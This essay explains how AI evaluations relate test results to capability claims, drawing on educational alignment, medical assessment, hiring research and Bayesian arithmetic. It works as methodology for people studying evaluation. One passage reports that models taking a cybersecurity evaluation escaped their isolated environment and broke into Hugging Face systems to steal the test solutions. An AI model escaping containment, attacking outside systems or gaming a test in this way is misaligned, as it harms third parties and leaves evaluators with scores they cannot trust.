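# Matching AI evaluation tasks to the capability level they certify

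## What does it mean for a test to match the capability it certifies?

Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories test AI models to support claims about what the models can do. Some claims concern usefulness, such as how well a model writes software, and others concern danger, such as whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The test is nearly always smaller and simpler than the ability in the claim, because nobody can observe "reasoning" directly and no responsible tester will have a model make a weapon to find out whether it can. Evaluators therefore have to judge how far a test result supports a conclusion about the larger ability. People who examine students and job applicants have long faced this problem, but AI evaluators have much less practice with it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from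 the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent ways of making such tests valid "are only beginning to emerge".

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a much-cited test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access for more than half an hour on average, answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

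Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. The expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so the 34% score corresponds to a *k* of 12% and the 65% score to a *k* of about 53%. The estimate is rough because real test-takers also rule out options they can see are wrong, but GPQA clearly separates people who know a field from people who don't.

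Developers report GPQA scores as measures of a broader capability. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it gave a score of 87% on GPQA as the measure of "graduate-level reasoning". *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) attributes the same practice to many other developers. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests asking what exactly somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

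A claim is a statement about a model that someone uses a test result to support, in this case that Claude reasons at graduate level. The test, GPQA, is a set of items (individually scored questions or exercises), each requiring the model to pick the right answer out of four in one of three sciences. Reuel considers the jump from evidence to claim "way too broad" and doubts that GPQA necessarily tests reasoning at all. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper behind the brief, takes a more measured view, which seems fairer. It accepts that success on GPQA suggests some component of reasoning, but argues that no one has shown how much of the score comes from reasoning and how much from specialist knowledge or memorised material.

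Readers also draw very different conclusions from the same 87% score. In Reuel's examples, one reader may infer that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three increasingly broad claims alongside GPQA and ask what support each would need.

- The narrowest is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. GPQA measures this directly, so what remains is to show that the questions cover the fields properly and that the result holds on similar questions elsewhere.
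- A wider claim is that the model can answer graduate-level scientific questions in general. For this somebody would have to show that GPQA scores predict results on other assessments, such as real graduate examinations. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.
- The widest is that the model has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond present human specialisms. Reasoning is an abstraction that no one can measure directly, so this claim needs everything the others need and construct validity besides.

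Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. The evidence for it comes partly from checking that scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and that they don't simply follow scores on tests of something else, such as memory. The idea comes from psychology, and Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, how good a test GPQA is depends on the claim it is used to support, and it is good evidence for the first claim on the list but poor evidence for the last.

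In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing models) from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

### How a test falls short

A test can cover the wrong subject matter. GPQA contains physics, chemistry and biology but no clinical cases, so anyone who cites a high GPQA score as evidence of accurate medical diagnosis assumes an unproven link between scientific and medical reasoning. Such gaps are fairly easy to find, because a reader can compare the test's topics with the claim.

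A test can also demand too little. A task's demand level is how much of a given ability, such as recall, reasoning or planning, the task requires, rated on an ordered scale. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals from remembering upwards, is a familiar scale of this type. Demand level differs from difficulty in the everyday sense. GPQA is hard, since specialists miss about a third of it, and it requires a very high level of specialist knowledge, but it requires almost no planning. The model doesn't have to choose a sequence of actions or recover from a mistake made an hour earlier. Someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a research project needs evidence on those abilities.

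Bean and colleagues describe a case in which the topic stays the same and only the demand changes. The American mathematics competition AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from old AIME questions would therefore not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers, which language models have tended to handle badly.

Artificial test conditions can also raise or lower a score. A model may receive a tidy, self-contained question where a real user would supply a muddled one, or it may respond to cues that it is being evaluated. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines external validity as whether results obtained under test conditions hold in the outside world. (NAAIMES is a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop common methods for evaluating AI.) About a fifth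 of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a fixed format, so a wrong answer may reflect trouble with the format rather than a lack of the ability being tested.

Whether a test matches a capability level depends mainly on what the test demands, and a mismatch in demand is the hardest kind to notice. A biology quiz that requires only recognition shares a topic with a claim about biological weapons, so the two look well paired on a list of evaluations. But the three faults often occur together, as they do in two examples from *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026). Batalis is a biochemist who writes on AI and biology with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

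In her first example, readers name the capital of Laos from memory, and then choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both versions provide some evidence of geographical knowledge, but the second requires only recognition, and its wrong options make that easier. Anyone who knows that the first three cities are in Europe can choose correctly without ever having heard of Vientiane. GPQA's wrong answers are surely much harder to rule out, and a model that scores far above the 25% expected from guessing is not relying on luck. Even so, the model is assured that one of the four options is right, and a scientist at work has no such assurance.

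The other example comes from laboratory biology, where some evaluations add errors to published protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and score a model on whether it can find them. Batalis points out that success there is not direct evidence that the model could help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment, although the two abilities may overlap. A tester who plants an error guarantees that a fault exists and that it is in the text. When a real experiment fails, the written protocol may be correct, and the cause may be a spoiled reagent, a contaminated culture or a handling mistake. Troubleshooting then involves suggesting possible causes, deciding which check would tell them apart, and revising the list when the result comes in. This takes more reasoning and planning, and the model must also work with incomplete information from a person who may describe it badly.

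Neither Batalis nor Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that such evaluations are worthless. Error-spotting is a proxy task, meaning a safer, cheaper or simpler task that testers use in place of the one the claim is about. Proxies are unavoidable where the real task is illegal or takes months. Testers also use them for convenience. NAAIMES warns that grading answers automatically creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score rather than what testers most want to measure.

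An end-to-end task is at the other extreme, because the model must get from the goal to a finished result with no step supplied by the tester. For example, it might have to break into a network when told only what to obtain, whereas a part-task might only require it to find a flaw in a given piece of code. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, though their sample ends in 2024 and consists of academic benchmarks, so it does not describe the tests that developers now build for dangerous capabilities. One drawback of end-to-end tasks is that a failure alone does not show which ability the model lacked. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues for keeping narrower reasoning tests for that reason.

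### From a test result to a decision about safeguards

Matching a test to the capability it certifies matters most when the result triggers an obligation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the usual process. The company starts with a threat scenario, a specific way in which a model could contribute to severe harm. One scenario in biology is that terrorists use known agents more often because a model has helped them. From the scenario, the company derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Staff then develop or adopt tests to indicate whether a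 model may have reached the threshold. After a verdict, an internal advisory group recommends the level and type of safeguards, and the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation. A model at High must have protections against misuse before release. At the upper threshold, "Critical", the company also undertakes to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The wording of a threshold determines what level of capability the claim requires, and that level is often very high. One version of the Critical threshold in cybersecurity requires that a model can devise and carry out novel attacks end to end against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. A quiz on computer security covers the same topic but tests little of that ability.

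Testers rule a capability in when they conclude that the model has it, and rule it out when they conclude that the model lacks it. What a pass or a failure proves depends on how the test compares with the claim. Testers may also reach neither conclusion, which can still have practical effects. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model then in development. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that the model, Astra, might meet the threshold, and said that this had added urgency to the company's work on safeguards.

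Any attempt to rule out a capability depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is by tuning their prompts on the same items they later report results for, which NAAIMES calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends keeping a separate set of items that nobody looks at during tuning.

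A test can also saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, its 198 hardest questions. By September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's public results table, *GPQA Diamond*, with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The gap between first and third place is about one and a half questions, which makes it hard to accept the description in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* of the set as still meaningfully separating the best systems. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Epoch AI also counts GPQA as saturated. Near-perfect scores show only that the models have reached the limit of what these questions can measure, not the limit of scientific ability.

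The biological threshold quoted above concerns uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who use the model with people who have, say, only internet search. GPQA and the protocol test both score a model working alone, so using either to support a claim about uplift requires a further inference from what the model can answer to what a novice can do with the answer.

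## How do examiners of people match a test to a level of skill?

American states publish curriculum standards listing what pupils in each grade should know and be able to do, then test whether pupils have met them. If a test is easier than its standard, pupils can pass without meeting the standard. Norman Webb, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin, developed a widely used way to check for this. *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education* (Webb, 1997) starts from the principle that a test should demand as much thinking as the standard does.

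One of Webb's examples is a national mathematics standard that expects high-school students to design a statistical experiment, conduct it, and interpret and communicate the outcome. Webb counts a test as misaligned with this standard if it gives students a finished data set and asks them to interpret it. Such a test covers the right topic but leaves out most of the work the standard requires.

### Webb's four levels and the 50% rule

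To compare a test with a standard, Webb needs a scale that applies to both. His guide, *Webb Alignment Criteria*, defines four "depth-of-knowledge" levels.

- Level 1 is recall. The pupil states a fact or definition, or follows a simple set procedure.
- Level 2 is the use of a skill or concept. The pupil has to make some decision about how to approach the task, as in classifying objects or comparing data.
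- Level 3 is strategic thinking. The pupil reasons, plans and uses evidence, for example by drawing a conclusion from observations and defending it.
- Level 4 is extended thinking, which means complex reasoning and planning, usually over a long period. Designing and conducting an experiment is at this level.

A task can be long without being demanding. A student who measures a river's temperature every day for a month and then graphs the results is working at level 2, because the work is repetitive. A study of the same river that has to take several variables into account is at level 4. The verb in a question is also an unreliable guide to its level, since interpreting a simple graph is level 2 and interpreting a complex one is level 3.

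Experts assign the levels. *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments* (Webb, 2006) describes a three-day meeting in Wisconsin where eight reading specialists examined the state's tests for seven grades. After training, they agreed together on the level of each objective (a specific statement under a broader standard). Each reviewer then rated the test items alone and matched them to objectives, and Webb averaged the ratings. Webb's 1997 monograph recommends at least five reviewers, and the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the main national school test, describes panels of five to eight.

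Webb requires at least 50% of the items for an objective to be at or above the objective's level. He reports a share between 40% and 50% as "weakly" meeting the criterion.

A test might cover a level-3 objective with 12 items, four at level 3 and eight at level 2. Only 33% of the items are at level 3, so the test fails. This matters because, if the pass mark is eight, a pupil can pass by getting only the level-2 items right, and the result would certify an ability the pupil never showed.

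More generally, suppose that *h* of *n* items are at or above the objective's level and the pass mark is *p*. A pupil can get up to *n* − *h* marks from the easier items, and so needs only *p* − (*n* − *h*) correct answers at or above the required level, or none if that number is negative. The results for 12 items and a pass mark of eight are as follows.

| Items at level 3 | Share of the 12 items | Verdict under Webb's rule | Fewest level-3 items a passing pupil can get right |
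|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | Not met | 0 |
| 5 | 42% | Weakly met | 1 |
| 6 | 50% | Met | 2 |

Webb justifies the 50% figure in the same way, using an example of six items and a pass mark of four. The argument holds only if the pass mark is above half, because at exactly half a pupil could pass a test that meets the rule without correctly answering any item at the required level.

Even with a higher pass mark, the rule gives a weak guarantee. Suppose the 12 items are multiple-choice with four options each, and six are at level 3. A pupil who can do all the level-2 items and none of the level-3 items needs at least two lucky guesses out of six to pass, and the chance of that is about 47%. A test that meets Webb's rule can measure the required level, but a user who wants proof that someone has reached that level should look at the score on the level-3 items alone.

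The Wisconsin review found a failure of this type in the grade 3 reading test. The test had 25 items on analysing a text, and the panel had placed all three objectives under that standard at level 3, but it rated most of the items at level 2. Webb recommended replacing at least four of the items and named five others as examples of level 3. At least three of those five were multiple-choice, since the test contained only two questions of any other type. In the reviewers' judgment, then, a multiple-choice question can require level-3 reasoning.

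Those judgments are the weak part of the method. Reviewer agreement in Wisconsin was high by the usual statistical measure, but averaging can hide disagreements that matter. Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of mathematics state-level standards and assessments*, found that accounting for reviewers' disagreement changed the conclusions and made the tests look less well aligned. In *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments*, Webb concedes that he set the acceptable levels pragmatically and that the verdicts are partly subjective. The 50% threshold is therefore a convention with a sensible argument behind it rather than a measured boundary between tests that work and tests that don't.

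### Miller's pyramid

Medical educators match tests to skills by asking how close the examination comes to a doctor's real work. In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, the physician and educator George Miller (1990) proposed a pyramid with four tiers, each with its own forms of examination. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) reports that Miller thought medical schools tested students' knowledge too much and their likely behaviour with patients too little.

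| Tier | What the candidate demonstrates | Suitable examination |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Knowledge of medicine | Written papers and ordinary multiple-choice questions |
| Knows how | Ability to apply that knowledge to a case | Essays, clinical problem-solving exercises and more complex multiple-choice questions |
| Shows how | Clinical skill under test conditions | Simulations and consultations with people trained to act as patients |
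| Does | Conduct in ordinary practice | Direct observation at work |

The best-known examination for the "shows how" tier is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through timed stations, where they might take a medical history or examine a patient while an assessor fills in a checklist. Even with realistic stations, this is still an examination, and Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, explains that Miller reserved the top tier for what happens in practice. By the same standard, an AI model that breaks into a network built for testing has reached only "shows how".

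Miller did not want medical schools to replace the lower tiers with the higher ones. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), he thought no single method could cover the complexity of medical practice. Memorial University's *Summative Assessment Procedure for Phase 4 Courses* applies this idea by combining evidence from all four tiers in its reports on medical students. For the "does" tier, the evidence includes cards on which students record the procedures they have performed and the patients they have seen.

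The top tier is also the hardest to test. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) says workplace assessment was largely unexplored when Miller wrote, though educators have since put much effort into it. It is still rare in some subjects. *Point-of-Care-ultrasound in undergraduate medical education*, a review of how medical schools assess bedside ultrasound skills, found that 131 of 157 articles reported tests in an artificial setting and only four reported tests in day-to-day clinical work. This is partly because almost half of the studies involved students who had not yet started clinical placements.

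The pyramid ranks examinations by realism, and a realistic task can require very little thought, so "does" is not equivalent to Webb's level 4. Taking a patient's blood pressure on a ward counts as "does", but it is a set procedure that Webb would place at level 1. A written case with conflicting symptoms is lower on the pyramid and may need much more reasoning.

Witheridge and colleagues make a related criticism of OSCEs. An assessor can see a student's questions and diagnosis but not the reasoning that connects them, and a student can reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year students in which OSCE scores did not correlate with scores for diagnostic reasoning or accuracy. The study is small, as they acknowledge, but it is a reason not to assume that a more realistic examination measures everything a written one does. They suggest having students explain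 their thinking aloud before and after the consultation.

### Evidence against strict matching

Webb and Miller both give good reasons for bringing a test closer to the ability it certifies, but neither scheme shows that a closer test predicts better. Webb makes this explicit in his 1997 monograph, where he distinguishes alignment from validity. Validity concerns the conclusions people draw from scores, while alignment concerns how well standards and tests work together to guide teaching. A state may want demanding tests because teachers pay more attention to what the tests cover, even if an easier test would rank the pupils in the same order.

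Hiring research directly studies how well tests predict job performance. In a work sample test, an applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a faulty engine for a mechanic's position. A job knowledge test, usually written, measures what the applicant knows about the work. If a test's predictive power came from its realism, work samples should predict job performance much better than job knowledge tests.

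Examiners of people don't match a test to a level of skill. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the estimates that Sackett's group published in 2022 after re-examining decades of pooled studies. The average validity was 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.33 for work samples.

"Validity" here means the correlation between people's test scores and a measure of their overall job performance, most often a supervisor's rating. This is narrower than construct validity. A value of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers adjust the figure upwards because inconsistency in supervisors' ratings makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The standard adjustment divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, an observed correlation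 of 0.31 becomes 0.40.

A further adjustment accounts for employers having already turned away many weak applicants, which means the people in a study differ less from one another than the people who applied. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers made this adjustment far too large, and some other specialists think the 2022 revision made it too small. The dispute makes little difference to the comparison between the two types of test. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates were 0.48 for job knowledge and 0.54 for work samples, and the 2022 revision reversed the order but also put the two close together.

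The studies behind the two averages covered different jobs and different people, and validity varied between settings by more than the gap between the averages (the standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.09), so the averages don't show that written tests are better. Both correlations are modest. If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, someone in the top half on a job knowledge test has about a 63% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with about 61% for a work sample. Correlations this size help an employer choose among hundreds of applicants, but they are weak evidence about what any one applicant can do.

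Sackett and colleagues' own conclusion favours a looser kind of matching. The best predictors on their list, which also include structured interviews at 0.42, tend to be specific to the job, while tests of general mental ability averaged 0.31. The researchers recommend building tests from a careful analysis of the work. On this reading, an employer can make a test less realistic with little loss of predictive accuracy but should keep the subject matter. Work samples, though, have only a small advantage over the general tests, at 0.33.

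Medical researchers have compared exam scores with patient deaths, a more serious outcome than a supervisor's opinion. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) linked doctors' scores on a written part of the US licensing examination to about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Patients of higher-scoring doctors were less likely to die in hospital. Each additional point was associated with a 0.2% relative fall in mortality, or roughly 4% per standard deviation.

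*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared written examination scores with supervisors' ratings from training for nearly 6,900 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the certification examination had an 8% lower death rate within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The supervisors' ratings showed no significant association with patients' outcomes. On Miller's pyramid, the ratings should be the better evidence because they draw on observation at work. But supervisors may be lenient, and their standards may differ between hospitals, whereas every candidate's examination is marked in the same way. Several of the researchers worked for the board that runs the examination, so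 an independent replication would be useful.

Both medical studies are observational, so better doctors may have worked in better hospitals to an extent that the statistical adjustments missed. The results are also not evidence about people who have only studied for the examination, because every doctor in the studies had finished medical school and years of supervised practice. The written score separated people who already had some practical skill.

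*Changes in postgraduate medical education and training in clinical radiology* reports that question format is almost completely unimportant for testing medical competence if the content is similar. Similar content means more than a shared topic, since one question about the lungs may test recall while another requires a diagnosis.

### Two reasons to trust a test

In *Construct Validity* (1983), the American psychologist Susan Embretson provided a way to reconcile these findings with Webb and Miller by separating two things that psychologists had tended to treat as one. Construct representation concerns the mental processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items. A researcher can study it by changing a feature of the items, such as the number of reasoning steps, and checking whether the items become harder as the theory predicts. Nomothetic span is the pattern of correlations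 between test scores and other measures, including later performance.

A test can be strong on either construct representation or nomothetic span and weak on the other. Webb's panels estimate construct representation from the wording of the items. Webb says in the 1997 monograph that studies of the mental operations students actually use would be better, but that they cost too much and take too long. The hiring and licensing results are evidence of nomothetic span. Answering a written question about engines doesn't require diagnosing a fault by sound or loosening a seized bolt, yet the score still predicts who will do well in the workshop.

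Written test scores probably correlate with practical skill because of how people acquire skills. A mechanic learns much of what a written test covers by repairing engines, so a high score is a sign of experience. Quick learners tend to gain both the knowledge and the manual skill. Psychologists have also found for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others. The correlation depends on these facts about the people taking the test.

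If people who had spent two years memorising textbooks and had never met a patient took the medical licensing examination, the questions and Webb's ratings of them would be the same. But a high score would no longer be a sign of clinical training, and there would be no reason to expect scores to still be linked to patients' survival.

A language model is more like those imaginary candidates than like a doctor. It learns much of its medicine from text, and it can hold far more facts than any specialist without the practical experience that people usually gain alongside them. Scores on different tests may rise together across AI models too, but researchers would have to establish that by studying models, not people. The result that Norcini and Boulet's group found for doctors does not automatically apply to a model that passes the licensing examination, and only trials with patients can show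 whether people who consult the model fare better.

Evidence about mental processes does not transfer automatically from people to AI either. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a test can have reasonable construct validity for people and still rest on assumptions that fail for AI. A model may have seen the questions in training, may work out an answer from similar ones, or may exploit an accidental pattern in the test. Her group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that required inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. When they produced the correct grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. For their other correct grids, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples but missed the intended concept.

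The models received the colours as numbers, and one described a rule based on properties of those numbers, which a person looking at the picture could not have used. AI models have improved a lot since o3, so the 70% figure may be out of date. Webb's method still has a problem, because a panel rates an item by imagining how a person would solve it. An item that needs level-3 reasoning from a pupil may need only recall from a model that has seen something similar.

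An evaluator must therefore establish a correlation among models before relying on it, by giving the same models both the easy test and the demanding task and comparing the scores. This is harder than with people. Norcini and Boulet's group could draw on some 2,500 doctors, while there are far fewer leading AI models, and many of them are successive versions from the same developer. A developer can also train its next model on material that resembles the easy test, which may raise the score without improving performance on the demanding task. A prediction based on the correlation in earlier models would then overstate what the new model can do.

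## Must a test be as demanding as the capability it certifies?

An evaluator can often rule out a capability with a test much easier than the capability itself. If a model can't explain what a computer network is, the evaluator doesn't need to build a network to test whether the model can attack one. Showing that a model has a capability usually takes a test about as demanding as the capability, because many models can explain networks but can't break into one.

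A model may fail a long, demanding task because of poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. Failing a hard test can therefore be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than failing an easy one.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change an estimate. The chance that a model is capable, given that it passed, is

P(capable | pass) = P(capable) × P(pass | capable) ÷ P(pass)

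where P(pass) counts the passes of capable and incapable models together. The same rule works for a fail.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model can attack a network unaided. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Their easy test is a set of questions about computer security, which 95% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones would pass. Their end-to-end test requires the model to break into a practice network, which 70% of capable models and only 2% of incapable ones would do.

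Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not. On the easy test, 190 capable and 480 incapable models pass, so a model that passes has a 190 in 670 chance of being capable. Of the 330 that fail, only 10 are capable. On the end-to-end test, 140 capable and 16 incapable models pass, and 60 of the 844 that fail are capable.

| Test (invented figures) | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
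|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security questions | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Breaking into a practice network | 70% | 2% | 90% | 7% |

Passing the easy test barely changes the original 20%, but failing it is more reassuring than failing the end-to-end test.

How much a pass tells the testers depends mostly on how many incapable models also pass, and how much a fail tells them depends mostly on how many capable models also fail. A test's difficulty matters only because it affects these two rates. If the testers improved their elicitation until 90% of capable models broke into the practice network, a failure there would lower the estimated probability that a model is capable to 2.5%, slightly lower than a failure on the easy test would. With unlimited time and money, they would have little reason to use the security questions. The questions are useful because they take little time and money to run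 and a capable model is unlikely to fail them by accident.

Passing several easy tests adds very little evidence beyond passing one, because the results are not independent. A model that has read a great deal about computer security will pass five tests like the first for that reason, whether or not it can attack anything. If the results were independent given the model's true capability, five passes would raise the estimate to 71%.

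The starting estimate also matters. If the evaluators had begun at 60%, a failure on the security questions would have left them at 16%, and few people would say that rules out the capability. A test that reassured people about one generation of models may not reassure them about the next, even if its questions and pass rates are the same.

The real pass rates for dangerous capabilities are unknown because nobody has a large group of models already known to have or lack them. So the calculation can't produce a trustworthy probability for a particular model. It does show that an evaluator who wants to rule a capability out has to argue that capable models would rarely fail the test, while one who wants to rule it in has to argue that incapable models would rarely pass.

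### When an easier test is enough

An evaluator can support the claim that capable models would rarely fail an easier test by showing that the capability requires the tested skill, or by measuring how closely the two are linked. Either way, the model must also fall far enough short of passing to leave a margin for later progress.

The claim that a model with the capability must pass an easier test is most convincing when the easier test is made from the hard one. Testers can take the end-to-end task and give the model hints or complete some of the steps for it. A model that could do the whole task should be able to do what remains, but it is much less certain to pass a quiz on the same subject. The hints may, however, push the model towards the testers' approach when it would have done better with its own.

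Test designers can easily mistake an unnecessary skill for a necessary one. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes a test by the start-up FutureHouse in which models received a biological protocol and a description of what had gone wrong, and had to find the cause. The models did much worse than PhD-level researchers. But the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't, so some of the failures may have come from not recalling facts that a model with web search would have looked up. Someone whose model can search the web doesn't need it to recall those facts unaided.

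CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by an intern at the Washington think tank, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained solutions to the test. The evaluation was meant to measure whether the models could solve its exercises, but they reached the goal without solving them, by carrying out a serious attack.

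Evaluators usually decide which skills are necessary by studying how people do the job. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that models may have a very different mix of abilities from people. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people miss. A test based on how people do the job would not detect this ability.

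Even a fairly uncommon alternative route greatly weakens a rule-out. Suppose that one in five capable models in the invented example lacks the tested security knowledge, fails the questions and attacks networks in some other way. The share of capable models that pass falls from 95% to 76%, and a failure lowers the estimated probability that a model is capable only to 13%, compared with 3% before. An evaluator who relies on the tested knowledge being necessary should therefore ask specialists to look for other routes, and let the model attempt some open-ended tasks without prescribing a method.

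If it is unclear whether a model must pass the easy test to pass the hard one, the evaluator can give the same models both tests and measure how often those that fail the easy test pass the hard one. A high overall correlation between the tests is not enough to rule a capability out, because a few such models can still exist. If 40 models failed the easy test and none of them passed the hard one, the true share that could pass might still be as high as about 7%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That calculation treats the 40 models as independent, which successive versions from one developer are not. It also assumes that the testers elicited the hard capability properly.

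Poor elicitation can make an easy test understate a model's capability too. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart think newer ones may depend less on scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain.

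The margin has to cover this kind of improvement as well as better models. Righetti cites the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which found that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, or roughly 27 percentage points a year. At that rate, a model 20 points below the danger level would have a successor at that level in about nine months, so a yearly test would come too late. Progress can also come in jumps, so nine months is a rough estimate and shouldn't be treated as a safe waiting period.

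### Should dangerous-capability tests be harder?

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks a test should be as demanding as the capability it certifies. To make the case, he imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The company starts with a test of specialist knowledge that web searches don't help with. The UK institute made such a test, and models did as well on it as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up online. But knowing facts is much easier than carrying out an experiment, so the company moves on to a test of troubleshooting, and then to a study of whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help.

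When the model passes, a sceptic can still object that the novices may have made something much easier than a dangerous pathogen, that they may have had a better laboratory than a terrorist would, or that some other obstacle, such as getting materials, might have stopped them. Righetti describes the tests as having "a weird one-directionality": a failure suggests that the model is probably safe, but a success does not settle whether it is dangerous. The top row of the table shows this pattern.

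He worries that if models improve quickly, they may pass every available test before anybody has one that would convince decision-makers to act, even though companies make their tests harder as models pass the old ones. Locking down a model or pausing development is expensive, and people will reasonably want strong evidence first. He predicted that models might match experts on all the existing tests by 2025 or 2026, which was at least partly right. According to CSIS, the UK institute reported in 2025 that leading models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests and outperformed experts on some troubleshooting tasks. Companies can no longer point to poor troubleshooting scores for reassurance, as they could in 2024.

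Righetti proposes starting from the most convincing test imaginable and working backwards. His "gold standard" is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, a laboratory set up like a garage, perhaps three months, and a large payment if they succeed. He accepts that the trial may be impractical or unethical in this form, and suggests trusted specialists could handle some of the riskiest steps.

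Even this trial would leave some questions open. Righetti asks whether 5% of participants succeeding would be enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. A reply under another posting of *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers the possibility that both groups do well. That would be bad news about the risk, but restricting the model would probably not help much, because the model would have made little difference. As with other hard tests, a positive result would be very good evidence that the capability exists, but a negative result would be weaker evidence that it doesn't. If the AI group did no better, the reason might be that novices used the model badly, or that the model was out of date by the time the trial ended.

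Defenders of easier tests reply that developers can use them as early warnings. A developer whose model is far from a dangerous capability learns little from an expensive trial, since the model will score close to zero. An easy test with a low alarm threshold would be enough, provided that the hard test is ready when a model reaches that threshold, or that the developer stops and waits for it. The EU's Joint Research Centre recommends a similar tiered strategy that reserves the more rigorous and costly evaluations for only some models.

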